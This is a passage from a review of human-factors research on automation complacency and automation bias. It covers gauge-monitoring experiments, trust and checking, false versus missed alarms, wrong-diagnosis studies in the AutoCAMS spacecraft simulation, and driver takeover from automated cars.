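In the first ten minutes, the constant and variable groups did not differ significantly in how many failures they caught. In every later ten-minute block, the variable group caught significantly more. Its catch rate exceeded 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. When the automation shut down, the constant group improved but still did not match the variable group.

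Both groups had detected a similarly high share of faults when they monitored the gauges manually, so the constant group could recognize a shifted pointer. Its members also took no longer than the variable group to respond to the failures they caught. The number of failures can't explain the difference either, because people whose automation had constant low reliability met more failures than the variable group and still caught a smaller share.

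In the 1993 paper's second experiment, which served as a control, watching the gauges was the only task. People detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. If the first experiment took 24 of the 40 participants, 16 remained for this one. The result suggests that steady automation makes people miss failures only when they also have other tasks to do.

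Parasuraman and colleagues explain the difference with psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of *premature cognitive commitment*, in which people form a fixed view of something when they first meet it and stop reconsidering it if it keeps behaving the same way. Automation that changes every ten minutes would prevent such a view from forming. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that a sudden increase in failures may draw attention to the gauges, and the extra attention may last into the next block.

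The difference between constant and variable reliability appeared again in a 1997 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, which Prinzel also describes. They moved the gauges to the centre of the screen to check whether participants had missed failures because the gauges were off to one side. Participants whose automation had constant reliability still monitored poorly.

The claim that the level of reliability doesn't matter is much weaker. It rests on a comparison between two groups of six people. The group using highly reliable automation met only two failures per block, so each person's catch rate for a block could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. In a larger experiment by Singh, Tiwari and Singh, 120 non-pilots used automation with low, moderate or high reliability, and constant high reliability made them worse at detecting malfunctions.

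A study's scoring method can hide whether operators notice the automation's failures. At 87.5% reliability, the computer would correct 14 of 16 faults even if the operator never looked at the gauges. That operator would score at most 12.5 points lower than one who caught everything, until the automation shut down and the inattentive operator's score fell to zero.

### Single failures and very reliable systems

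Two failures every ten minutes is far more than a pilot would accept from real equipment. In a 1996 experiment, Molloy and Parasuraman included only one automation failure in a session. People were less likely to detect it when it came late in the session than early, so a short test may make monitoring look better than it is.

*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two experiments with more realistic levels of reliability. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether participants would detect a single failure over three sessions. High reliability severely impaired monitoring, and performance declined further as participants gained experience with the system. Participants monitored worst on the displays that took more thought to read.

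In these experiments, trust also rose and monitoring got worse as reliability increased, which is some of the clearest evidence that trust and monitoring are connected. Bailey's 2004 dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, appears to describe the same two experiments. It adds that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and more frequent use of it, monitored less well overall. This agrees with the negative average correlation between trust and monitoring in Patton's review.

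The link between trust and monitoring may still be weaker than it looks, because reliability affects both. Suppose everyone with a very reliable system rates their trust at 8 out of 10 and catches 30% of failures, while everyone with a less reliable one rates it at 5 and catches 60%. Across all participants, trust would predict the catch rate perfectly. But if an airline's pilots all used the same system, their ratings wouldn't help it predict who will miss the next failure. To test whether trust can predict this, researchers have to calculate the correlation separately at each level of reliability.

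### How often a person should look

In a 2000 paper, Moray and Inagaki argued that missed failures don't prove complacency. A person with several tasks can't watch everything at once, so even an optimal observer, who divides their attention in the best possible way, will miss some failures. They would call a person complacent only if that person samples (looks at) the automation less often than an optimal observer would.

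A small example shows how an optimal observer can miss failures. Suppose each failure is visible for ten seconds, as in the flight simulation. A person glances at the gauges at regular intervals and recognizes any failure they see. If they look every 30 seconds, they will catch a third of the failures. Each look loses them one point, because they neglect the tracking task for a moment, and each failure they catch earns them 20 points.

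| Time between looks | Looks in ten minutes | Failures caught | Points with 2 failures | Points with 7 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 60 | 100% | −20 | +80 |
| 20 seconds | 30 | 50% | −10 | +40 |
| 30 seconds | 20 | 33% | −7 | +27 |
| Never looks | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

When catching a failure earns 20 points, the best strategy is to look every ten seconds if there are seven failures and never to look if there are two, even though that means missing both. If catching a failure earned 100 points, looking every ten seconds would be best for either number of failures. With two failures, a person who looks every 30 seconds and catches a third of them is therefore checking too often at 20 points per failure and too rarely at 100. The catch rate is the same at either point value, so it can't show whether the person is complacent.

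The 1993 conclusions have a serious problem. The instructions were to focus on the manual tasks and also to catch the automation's failures but, as far as the 1992 account describes them, did not specify how much a missed failure would count against participants. Without that, researchers can't calculate how often participants should have checked the automation, and key presses don't show how often they did.

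The objection does little to weaken the comparison between the variable and constant groups. The variable group caught more failures, but its tracking and fuel management were not significantly worse. If the constant group had been neglecting the gauges for the sake of these manual tasks, it should have done better at them. With 12 people in each group, a small advantage could have gone undetected, but the results suggest that the constant group could have checked the gauges more often without doing much worse at the manual tasks.

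*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* reaches a different conclusion. It reanalyzes earlier data using a model that assigns a cost to each way of dividing attention. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, but became more efficient over time. The paper argues that this improvement is inconsistent with complacency causing their poor monitoring. However, people can improve and still check too little. The model also gives the same optimal strategy for every level of reliability, unlike the example above, where the best strategy depends on how many failures the automation leaves. Any judgment of complacency therefore depends on the costs researchers assume.

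Eye tracking can measure how often people look at the automation. Merritt and colleagues cite several studies in which people who missed automation errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. This supports the idea that they missed errors because they didn't look, but comparing them with more successful participants doesn't show how much looking would have been optimal.

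Researchers who want to measure complacency should therefore tell participants what each task is worth, calculate the best sampling strategy before the test and record where people look. For some tasks, such as the spacecraft simulation, they can list the readings that a proper check requires instead of calculating a strategy. If they only want to know how many failures operators will miss, the catch rate is enough, because a missed failure does the same harm however well the operator divided their attention.

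### False alarms and missed alarms

The automation in the flight simulation failed silently. An alarm system can also fail by sounding when nothing is wrong, and people may respond differently to these two kinds of error.

Silent failures can be disastrous. Prinzel describes how a Northwest Airlines plane crashed just after take-off from Detroit in 1987, killing 154 people and leaving one survivor. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats on the wings, and the take-off warning system did not alert them. US accident investigators attributed the crash to the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist, which would have prompted them to check the flaps and slats. They named the warning system's failure to sound as a contributing factor.

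An operator can't tell from a reliability figure alone whether to be more careful when an alarm sounds or when it is silent. Suppose two alarm systems each monitor 1,000 flights, 50 of which have a fault, and each makes 30 errors.

| | Makes false alarms | Misses faults |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 97% | 97% |
| Alarms | 80 | 20 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 63% | 100% |
| Silent flights | 920 | 980 |
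| Share of silent flights without a fault | 100% | 97% |

Operators have good reason to check the first system's alarms before acting on them, but no reason to look for faults while it is silent. With the second, they should act on every alarm and also check for faults when no alarm sounds. Lower compliance with the first system and lower reliance on the second are therefore sensible responses.

In practice, people don't fully separate compliance from reliance. *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; published in *Human Factors* in 2007) compared people who had no aid, a perfect aid, an aid prone to false alarms or one prone to misses. Misses mainly reduced reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. In the example above, someone who reacted this way to the first system would waste time looking for faults while it was silent,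 even though its silence always means there is no fault.

Readers who compare such studies need to check how each one defines "reliance" and "compliance". *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, by Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, swaps the two terms when describing Dixon's results, using "reliance" for agreeing when the aid reports a problem and "compliance" for agreeing when it reports none.

False alarms might reduce trust more than misses do because they are easier to notice. A person who hears an alarm can check and find nothing wrong, but may never learn about a missed fault. *Type of automation failure* (Johnson, 2004) reports an experiment with decision aids in which false alarms reduced trust more than misses did. Jackson and colleagues made both kinds of error equally noticeable in their drone experiment and did not find that difference, so noticeability probably explains at least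 part of it.

The two kinds of error still had opposite effects on compliance and reliance in the drone experiment. But comparing two imperfect aids shows only which kind of error reduces each behaviour more. False alarms could also reduce reliance somewhat, as Dixon and colleagues found.

In another example of trust not matching behaviour, older and younger adults in Johnson's experiment reported similar levels of trust but relied on the automation to different degrees. Johnson attributes the difference in reliance to differences in perceived workload.

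Eye movements can show what people do while an alarm is silent. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked where people looked as they flew a simulated drone, searched the ground and monitored the aircraft's systems. One group had no automated monitor, one had a perfect monitor, and two had monitors that were 60% reliable, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses.

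### When checking every alarm is reasonable

Zuniga and colleagues tested whether people respond to an alarm's false alarms, its misses or simply how often it sounds. Sixty students collected minerals in a simulated mine by keeping the mouse inside a moving box. A tone told them when a cart in a hidden window was ready, but they had to switch windows to see it. Four groups used alarms with the same sensitivity, a d′ of 2.32, but different criteria. The alarms ranged from one that sounded for 91% of ready carts and 15% of unready ones to one that sounded for 67% and 3%.

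Students checked the cart after about 97% of alarms, and this share did not differ between groups, so they made more checks when the alarm sounded more often. They did not make significantly more checks without an alarm when the alarm missed more carts, but they were not told about each miss.

The rewards let us judge some of this behaviour against the standard that Moray and Inagaki proposed. Tracking earned three minerals per second, and responding to a ready cart earned 100. If a check took two seconds, it meant losing six minerals from tracking, so it was worthwhile whenever the chance of finding a ready cart was above 6%. Most alarms were right in every group, so checking after nearly every one was a good strategy rather than overtrust.

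Checking after an alarm also differs from obeying it. Students lost 50 minerals if they responded to a cart that wasn't ready, so they had good reason to check first. Counting every response to an alarm as compliance lumps together operators who verify the warning and those who act on it blindly. To measure commission errors, researchers have to record what operators do after checking.

### Competing tasks, experience and practice

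In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with automated ones for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't remove it.

The first conclusion has the best support, because the 1993 paper tested the same gauges with and without other tasks. It also changes what complacency means. According to Merritt and colleagues, the review describes complacency as a shift of attention towards manual tasks, which may be rational when the automation is very reliable. People under pressure can make that shift even if they have little trust in the automation. But Ranes and colleagues still use "complacency" to mean excessive trust in a system, so studies of complacency may be about either attention or attitude.

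The finding about experts is a reason not to assume that professionals are immune, but it doesn't show that they miss as many failures as novices. The experiments by Singh and colleagues used non-pilots, and pilots may have scanning habits that students lack. An airline that wants to know what share of failures its own crews catch has to test those crews.

The constant group in the 1992 account had 100 minutes of practice with the automation without reaching a high catch rate, and Bailey and Scerbo found that monitoring got worse with experience. People can't learn from failures they never find out about, which helps explain these results. Training that reveals those failures might work better, and the results for spacecraft operators who had experienced missed alarms in training suggest that it does.

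Another option is to give operators the task back from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, compared two ways of deciding when to do this. A model-based system follows a rule set in advance, while a performance-based system responds to how well the person is doing. Both improved monitoring of the automation. The schedule of manual work in a test can therefore affect the catch rate, and a test with regular manual periods may overestimate how many failures operators will catch in a workplace where they never do the task by hand.

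### Whether complacency questionnaires predict detection

If people miss failures partly because of a lasting personal tendency, a questionnaire might identify those most at risk. The best-known one is the *Complacency Potential Rating Scale*, which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published in 1993. Respondents rate how much they agree with statements about familiar technology, such as that they feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller.

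Merritt and colleagues say that many studies have found that scores on this scale correlate with task performance or error detection. Prinzel describes the relationship with monitoring in one of the original studies as modest. The statements mostly concern trust in machines, so the scale has the same basic weakness as a trust rating. It doesn't cover what people do when they are busy and the automation might be wrong.

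MITRE (2021), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, reports a study of 40 students in which those with high complacency scores monitored the automation less well than those with low scores. The scores predicted monitoring, but the result is hard to interpret because the high scorers also did worse at the manual tracking task. If they had missed failures because they were attending to the manual task, they should have tracked as well as the others, or better.

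Their other questionnaire results suggest that high scorers may instead have missed failures because their attention wandered in general, whatever they thought of automation. Complacency scores correlated at .71 with a measure of everyday lapses of attention and memory, which means the two measures shared about half their variation. Complacency scores also correlated at .60 with a measure of how easily people get bored.

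Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new statements about using and monitoring automation under high workload, to try to measure something closer to behaviour. The statements formed two groups, one about using automation to reduce workload and one about monitoring it. Only the monitoring statements were significantly related to the measure of complacency, which was based on how often people said they would check the automation in imagined situations (r = −.42). This correlation accounts for about 18% of the variation, but both measures come from the same survey, and people who say monitoring is important are likely to say they would do it.

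Operators' confidence in their own ability may also matter. In Prinzel's study, people who believed more strongly in their ability to monitor were less prone to complacency, but they also managed their workload less effectively. Selecting operators for this confidence could therefore involve a trade-off.

Researchers could test whether a complacency questionnaire is useful for selecting operators by giving it to people before the flight simulation, then having them monitor the gauges with and without automation while doing the same competing tasks. If high scorers miss more faults than low scorers in both conditions, the questionnaire is measuring a general attention problem. If they miss more only with automation, it is measuring something specific to automation. In that case, researchers can check whether it predicts missed failures better than a short practice session with a few seeded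 errors.

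## Tests of whether operators check wrong advice

An operator who gets a diagnosis or instruction from an automated aid knows there is something to check, unlike the people who had to notice a shifted gauge pointer by themselves. Researchers who study wrong advice therefore ask whether operators check it before acting, and whether they take in what they find.

### Early flight simulations

In the 1998 paper *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpit displays fly simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors.

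One of the commission errors was shutting down an engine after a false fire warning. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recalls that pilots defended this decision by saying they had seen several other signs of a fire, none of which had been there. Pilots who said they felt more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This correlation doesn't show that holding pilots accountable would make them check more.

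*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared people with and without an aid. Eighty students kept a target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for the other six.

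| | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|
| Right responses to the 88 ordinary events | 94% | 82% |
| Unannounced events missed (omission errors) | 41% | 3% |
| Wrong instructions followed (commission errors) | 65% | – |
| Right responses to all 100 events | 89% | 84% |

As with the hospital's pharmacists, the aid improved overall performance but made people worse on the cases it got wrong. The size of the difference in omission errors is slightly uncertain, because the 41% comes from an average of 2.44 misses out of six, while Skitka's discussion gives a figure that implies 35%. Pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing an unannounced event. This may partly explain why unaided students noticed 97% of these events but responded correctly to only 82% of the ordinary ones.

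Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment in 1999, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the result as a warning about modern cockpit design. The students followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions even though, on average, they underestimated its accuracy, putting it at 82% when the true figure was 94%.

Differences between students, by contrast, are some of the strongest evidence that attitudes can predict commission errors. Students who believed the aid made them more accurate followed more of its wrong instructions (r = .59), as did those who said it let them off-load responsibility (r = .66). These correlations account for about 35% and 44% of the variation. All the students used the same aid, so differences in its reliability can't explain the link. However, they answered the questions after the task, when those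 who had followed the aid most had good reason to say they had left the work to it. The sample was also small, at 39 people.

The results on perceived reliability are harder to use because Skitka's table and text disagree. In the table, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer commission errors (r = −.44). According to the text, students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. The table fits the other correlations better.

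A second experiment in the same report tested several ways to make people check, using 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. The researchers told some that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. A third group also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. The three groups followed an average of 3.8, 3.3 and 2.6 of the six wrong instructions. Only the third group did significantly better than the others. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no significant difference, and neither did a second crew member. None of these measures significantly reduced omission errors.

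Professional pilots also followed wrong advice in a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, in which they had to deal with ice forming on a simulated aircraft. One aid showed whether the ice was on the wings or the tailplane, while another also told the pilot what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the aid gave commands or the icing condition was unfamiliar. Manzey and colleagues attribute this mainly to pilots following the wrong advice although the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. They also describe a 2007 experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman on command and control decisions, in which wrong advice again made people less accurate than they were without an aid. Accuracy fell most when the aid recommended one specific decision.

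Comparisons with unaided people show how much harm wrong advice does, but not how the harm happens. A student in Skitka's experiment who followed a wrong instruction about a gauge may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and believed the aid anyway. Researchers can't tell which from button presses. They also can't rely on asking people afterwards what they saw, because people can misremember, as did the pilots who recalled signs of a fire that never existed.

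### How AutoCAMS records checking

A program called AutoCAMS simulates the spacecraft described at the beginning. It hides each reading until the student clicks on it, so its log records every reading the student opened and when. Recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon that appears about twice a minute also compete for the student's attention.

Manzey and colleagues use the log to calculate three measures of checking:

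- **Verification time** is the time from the alarm to the student's first repair order, whether or not the order is right.
- **Necessary readings sampled** is the share of the readings needed to confirm or rule out a diagnosis that the student opened before sending that order.
- **Relevant readings sampled** is the same share for all readings that could help, including those the student can do without.

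The task analysis determines which readings count. For the hardest faults, the necessary steps also include two interventions in the system.

Whether a study measures necessary or relevant readings can reverse its conclusion. Suppose that five readings are relevant to a diagnosis and two of them are necessary. A student who opens four, including both necessary ones, scores 100% for necessary readings and 80% for relevant ones. If the student later opens only the two necessary ones, the scores are 100% and 40%. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students similarly opened fewer and fewer of the relevant readings as the session went on, but the share of necessary readings they opened stayed at about 93.5%. They had mostly learned which readings they could safely skip, but a researcher who expected them to open every relevant reading would have concluded that they were growing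 complacent.

Verification time is harder to interpret because it includes everything a student does before sending the order. In the same experiment, students whose aid carried out the repair itself started the right repair after about 21 seconds, compared with about 28 seconds for students with less automated aids. They skipped more of the required steps on the hardest faults. But they only had to confirm the diagnosis, while the others had to choose the repair order themselves, which may explain some of the difference. A 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues had a similar problem. Its most automated aid started the repair unless the person vetoed it within a fixed time. People spent longer checking with this aid, but the time limit put them under different time pressure from everyone else.

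An advantage of all three measures is that researchers can calculate them even when the aid is right. A student who handles 20 correct diagnoses provides 20 checking scores before any error has alerted the student that the aid makes mistakes.

### Whether checking predicts who catches the error

The earlier AutoCAMS experiment by Bahner and colleagues provides evidence that these scores can predict errors. In it, 23 students dealt with 14 faults over 100 minutes. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the last one, and 74% of the students followed the wrong diagnosis.

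During the first nine faults, when the aid was still working perfectly, students who later caught its wrong diagnosis opened 89% of the relevant readings, while those who later followed it opened 49%. The gap is large, but the exact figures are uncertain because only about six students caught the error. A researcher could have used these checking rates to make a reasonable guess at who would follow the wrong diagnosis before it appeared.

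Checking scores did not predict errors equally well in every experiment. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened about as many of the necessary readings as those who rejected it. Students in that experiment almost always checked, so their scores varied too little to predict who would follow the diagnosis. Bahner's students opened only 60% of the relevant readings on average, which left plenty of room for careful and careless people to score differently. Checking scores are therefore likely to be most useful where many people skip the check.

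The scores also apply only to the function that researchers measured. Bahner and her co-authors counted how many readings students opened in the two minutes before each fault, while the aid showed no alarm. Students who later followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened fewer readings in those periods. The count also did not distinguish students who noticed the first time the aid failed to give an alarm from those who did not.

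### Meeting failures in training

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used AutoCAMS to test whether people check the aid more after seeing it fail. During training, some of the 24 participants received wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that the aid might fail. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. However, the training did not protect everyone, and Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the test.

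The benefit seems to be limited to the kind of failure people have experienced. According to Bahner and colleagues, participants in another study who had experienced wrong diagnoses did not look at the system more often when there was no alarm. In their own experiment, students who had experienced missed alarms during training did look more often when there was no alarm, but they did not check diagnoses more.

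| Failure met in training | Checking of diagnoses | Looking while there is no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | More | No clear change |
| Missed alarms | No clear change | More |

Before a fault, students who had experienced missed alarms opened about 19 readings per minute, compared with 14 for students who had only heard that failures could occur. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of the experienced group overlooked it, compared with 80% of the others. At the second missed fault, the figures were 18% and 22%.

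The second group had apparently learned from one missed alarm during the test what the first group had learned in training. Averaging the two events would give omission rates of about 18% and 51% and hide how quickly the difference disappeared. It would also hide how a new operator will handle the first failure, which is the result that matters most to an employer.

The groups were small, but the results suggest that such training should include every kind of failure operators may face. A verbal warning is not enough, since all the students in these experiments had heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it.

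### A first wrong diagnosis after 18 right ones

The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues included a control group, which helps to interpret the catch rate. They divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. The control group diagnosed and repaired every fault by hand. The second group had an aid that gave only a diagnosis, the third had one that also listed the necessary actions, and the fourth had one that carried out the actions once the student confirmed the diagnosis.

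The three aided groups worked manually for 40 minutes, then with their aid for three 40-minute blocks. The aid correctly diagnosed six faults in each block, then misdiagnosed a seventh at the end of the third block. The unaided group faced this last fault without being given a diagnosis.

| Group | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 7 of 14 (50%) |
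| Diagnosis and automatic repair | 5 of 14 (36%) |

In the unaided group, 13 of 14 trained students diagnosed the fault correctly, so the fault's difficulty alone can't explain the aided students' mistakes. The difference between the three aids is too small to interpret with 14 students in each group. Even for all aided students together (18 of 42), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 58%.

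When the aid was right, nearly all of the aided students' first repair orders were right too, so the students who rejected the wrong diagnosis must have rejected very few correct ones. Unaided students got about 91% right in the same blocks. If everyone who rejected the wrong diagnosis went on to find the real fault, aided students would have handled about 98% of the 19 faults correctly, against 91% for unaided students. The aid was worth having over the whole session, although it made students much more likely to get the last fault wrong.

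Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, and seven had skipped part of the check. The researchers then divided the time students spent on checking by the number of readings they opened. While the aid was right, this time per reading did not differ between students who would later catch the error and those who would miss it. On the wrong diagnosis, students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than before, while those who missed it spent the same time as before.

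This pattern suggests that the second group carried out the steps of the check without noticing that anything was different. The extra time may be a result of noticing the error, because someone who sees an unexpected number will stop to think about it, so the pattern doesn't show that reading more slowly helps people catch errors. Mosier describes a 2007 study in which pilots likewise took longer and double-checked more when their information conflicted.

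Reading times also can't rule out that some of the 11 students saw the contradiction and quickly decided to believe the aid. To find out, Manzey and colleagues needed to know what the students had noticed.

### Looking without taking in

Their second experiment, with the 88 students described at the beginning, added a questionnaire. The simulation stopped as soon as a student confirmed or rejected the wrong diagnosis. The student then had to report which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened to check it, and how the critical readings related to each other. The researchers had told the students to expect five half-hour blocks, so they couldn't guess which fault would be the last.

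The researchers compared the answers with the log and found that, of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had checked incompletely, four had looked without taking in what they saw, and one had discounted the evidence.

Manzey and colleagues compare looking at information without taking it in to *inattentional blindness*, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. In an aviation study they cite, pilots looked at the display showing their flight computer's mode and still made errors about the mode.

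The answers of the students who caught the error make this interpretation more convincing. Of the 77 who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked, whereas such poor recall was common among students who had opened everything and still missed the error.

Three of the four students who seemed to have looked at the nitrogen flow without taking it in may instead have misremembered it. They recalled the flow as normal, which it would have been if the aid's diagnosis had been right. They may have briefly registered that it was low, accepted the diagnosis and then filled in their memory with what the diagnosis implied, much as the pilots remembered signs of a fire. The questionnaire came immediately after the decision, which left little time for forgetting, but a memory can still change once a person has made up their mind.

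Researchers could test this by stopping some participants after a *correct* diagnosis and asking them the same questions. If many of them can't report the readings they just opened either, inattentive checking is normal and usually harmless until the aid is wrong. If nearly all of them can report the readings, the poor recall is more likely to be connected with accepting a diagnosis that didn't fit.

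Eye tracking, like click records, doesn't show what people took in, so researchers who want to know why people follow wrong advice need both a record of where they looked and a question about what they saw. With only the questionnaire, a researcher couldn't tell whether a student who reported a reading incorrectly had misread it or never opened it.

To measure diagnosis and repair as well, researchers could stop the session for a random half of the participants to find out what they took in, and let the rest continue to see whether they recover.

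These distinctions also matter for choosing a remedy. A system that makes operators open every necessary reading before confirming a diagnosis might have helped the six students with incomplete checks, but the other five had already opened them all. Asking operators to enter the value they have just read might help those who open a reading without taking it in, although the AutoCAMS experiments did not test this.

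### Trust, checking and errors side by side

The second experiment is especially useful for judging trust ratings because Manzey and colleagues measured trust, checking and commission errors in the same study. Half the students had already received a wrong diagnosis before the critical wrong diagnosis, which came after five or 20 correct ones. The researchers analysed trust and checking only in the two groups with 20 correct diagnoses.

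| | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the critical error (20 correct) | Rose | Fell, then slowly recovered, but stayed lower |
| Necessary readings opened (20 correct) | 92.0% | 97.4% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis (20 correct) | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis (5 correct) | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis (both) | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

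The results support using trust as a proxy, but more weakly than the percentages suggest. Students who had seen the aid fail trusted it less, checked it more and followed fewer wrong diagnoses. But in the groups for which the paper reports trust and checking, the number of students who made commission errors differed by only one. Nearly all of the overall difference, 9 against 2, comes from the groups that saw five correct diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues report that this overall difference is statistically significant, but an exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives a p-value of about .05.

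Trust and checking also changed differently over time. After the early failure, trust dropped sharply, then recovered as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, while checking stayed nearly perfect throughout. In the group with no early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, but the students did not check significantly less. Based on the trust ratings alone, one would have expected both groups to become more careless during the session. However, both groups opened more than 90% of the necessary readings, so changes in checking would have been hard to detect.

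Seeing the aid fail could have affected trust and checking separately. A student who has caught a wrong diagnosis knows that checking can catch errors, and may keep checking out of habit long after their opinion of the aid has improved. Comparing the groups doesn't separate this from an effect of trust on checking. It also doesn't show whether the most trusting students within a group were the ones who followed the wrong diagnosis. The paper doesn't report that correlation, which would have meant little with two or three errors in a group.

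A longer run of correct diagnoses also didn't make people more likely to follow the wrong one. Six of 44 students followed it after five correct diagnoses, and five of 44 followed it after 20. The session lasted two hours at most, so this doesn't rule out that people become careless over months of correct advice.

### Why the rates differ so much

The share of wrong advice that people followed varied widely between these experiments, even when they used the same simulation.

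| Experiment | People who received wrong advice | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka, first experiment | 39 students, six wrong instructions each | 65% |
| Bahner and colleagues (missed alarms in training) | 23 students, one wrong diagnosis each | 74% |
| Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (wrong diagnoses in training) | 24 participants | 21% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 students, one wrong diagnosis each | 43% |
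| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 students, one critical wrong diagnosis each | 12.5% |

Chance explains some of the variation. In both experiments by Manzey and colleagues, one group used the aid with automatic repair and received a first wrong diagnosis after 18 or 20 correct ones. In the first experiment, 5 of 14 students (36%) followed the wrong diagnosis, and in the second, 3 of 22 (14%) did. Groups this small could easily differ by that much even if the true rate were the same.

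Differences in design probably explain more. The experiments varied in how much effort a check took, how clearly the evidence contradicted the advice, and what participants had experienced before. Comparisons within an experiment, such as between aided and unaided students on the same fault, are therefore more informative than the individual percentages, none of which shows how often people in general follow wrong advice.

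Most of the participants were students. Manzey and colleagues chose engineering students because they resemble the people who operate such systems, and trained them for hours. Professional pilots also followed wrong advice in the icing and engine-fire experiments, but we can't infer from those results how often a control room operator with ten years of experience would open the necessary readings or take in what they show.

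Checking in AutoCAMS also differs from checking in a workplace in two ways. The students had to click to see readings, while operators of real equipment can often see several at once and may need only a glance. The researchers had also recently told the students to check every diagnosis, which may explain why the students opened more than 90% of the necessary readings. People at work may be busier and further from their last training. In the 2007 study that Mosier describes, pilots under time pressure searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses.

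Each catch rate in the AutoCAMS experiments depends on one wrong diagnosis. Researchers could instead give different people different errors, as in the pharmacist study. With 80 participants and eight wrong diagnoses, ten people would see each one. Every participant would still experience a first failure, but the catch rate would no longer depend on how easy it is to notice one low nitrogen flow.

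## Tests of whether people take over in time

When a car steers itself, the driver has to correct a wrong or missing action before it does harm, rather than confirm or reject a diagnosis. The students in the spacecraft simulation could spend 20 seconds or more on a check, but a driver may have only three.

In a typical test, people drive or fly for a while with automation that works perfectly, and then researchers stage a failure. The researchers record whether people take over, how quickly they react, how well they handle the vehicle and whether they crash.

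### Failures with and without a warning

Some automated cars can ask the driver to take over, usually with a sound and a message. After a *takeover request*, drivers know that something needs their attention, so a test with these requests measures only how they respond. In a *silent failure*, the car gives no warning. The driver has to notice the problem and realize that the car isn't dealing with it, so a test with silent failures also measures detection.

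A test that uses only takeover requests can make a system look safer than it is, because a car can't issue a request for an obstacle it doesn't detect. Suppose a car reaches its limits 100 times and issues a request in 90 of these cases. Drivers handle 98% of the cases with a request and 60% of those without one. There would be about two crashes after a request and four without one, so researchers who tested only requests would miss about two-thirds of the crashes.

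Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, distinguish silent failures, in which the system does not work as intended, from limitations described in the manual, such as not detecting objects on the road. Both can be automation errors in the sense used here, because the car fails to act when it needs to, and in both cases the driver may get no warning.

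When the system asks the driver to take over, researchers measure reaction time from the alert. In a silent failure there is no alert, so they measure it from the moment the driver could first see that something was wrong, as they do for time to detection.

People who have handed over control are often slow to take it back, which researchers call the *out-of-the-loop problem*. In *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) describe operators who take longer to detect a failure, decide whether to intervene and find the right action, or who can't do so at all. They suspect that mind wandering is part of the cause. In a flight simulator experiment they cite, pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when the pilots did not interact with the system.

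A driver who swerves into oncoming traffic after half a second has reacted faster, but less safely, than one who brakes smoothly after a full second. Researchers therefore record reaction time along with measures such as *time to collision*, the time left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, drivers who supervised automation started their first manoeuvre later than those driving manually, and had less time to collision.

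Tests that stage a failure don't measure the takeovers that drivers make before anything goes wrong. A driver who takes over before a difficult junction may avoid an error that they would have been too slow to correct. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver assistance systems, who often switched the automation off because they expected it to fail. Nordhoff recruited them in online communities for Tesla owners, so they may be unusually attentive to the system's weaknesses.

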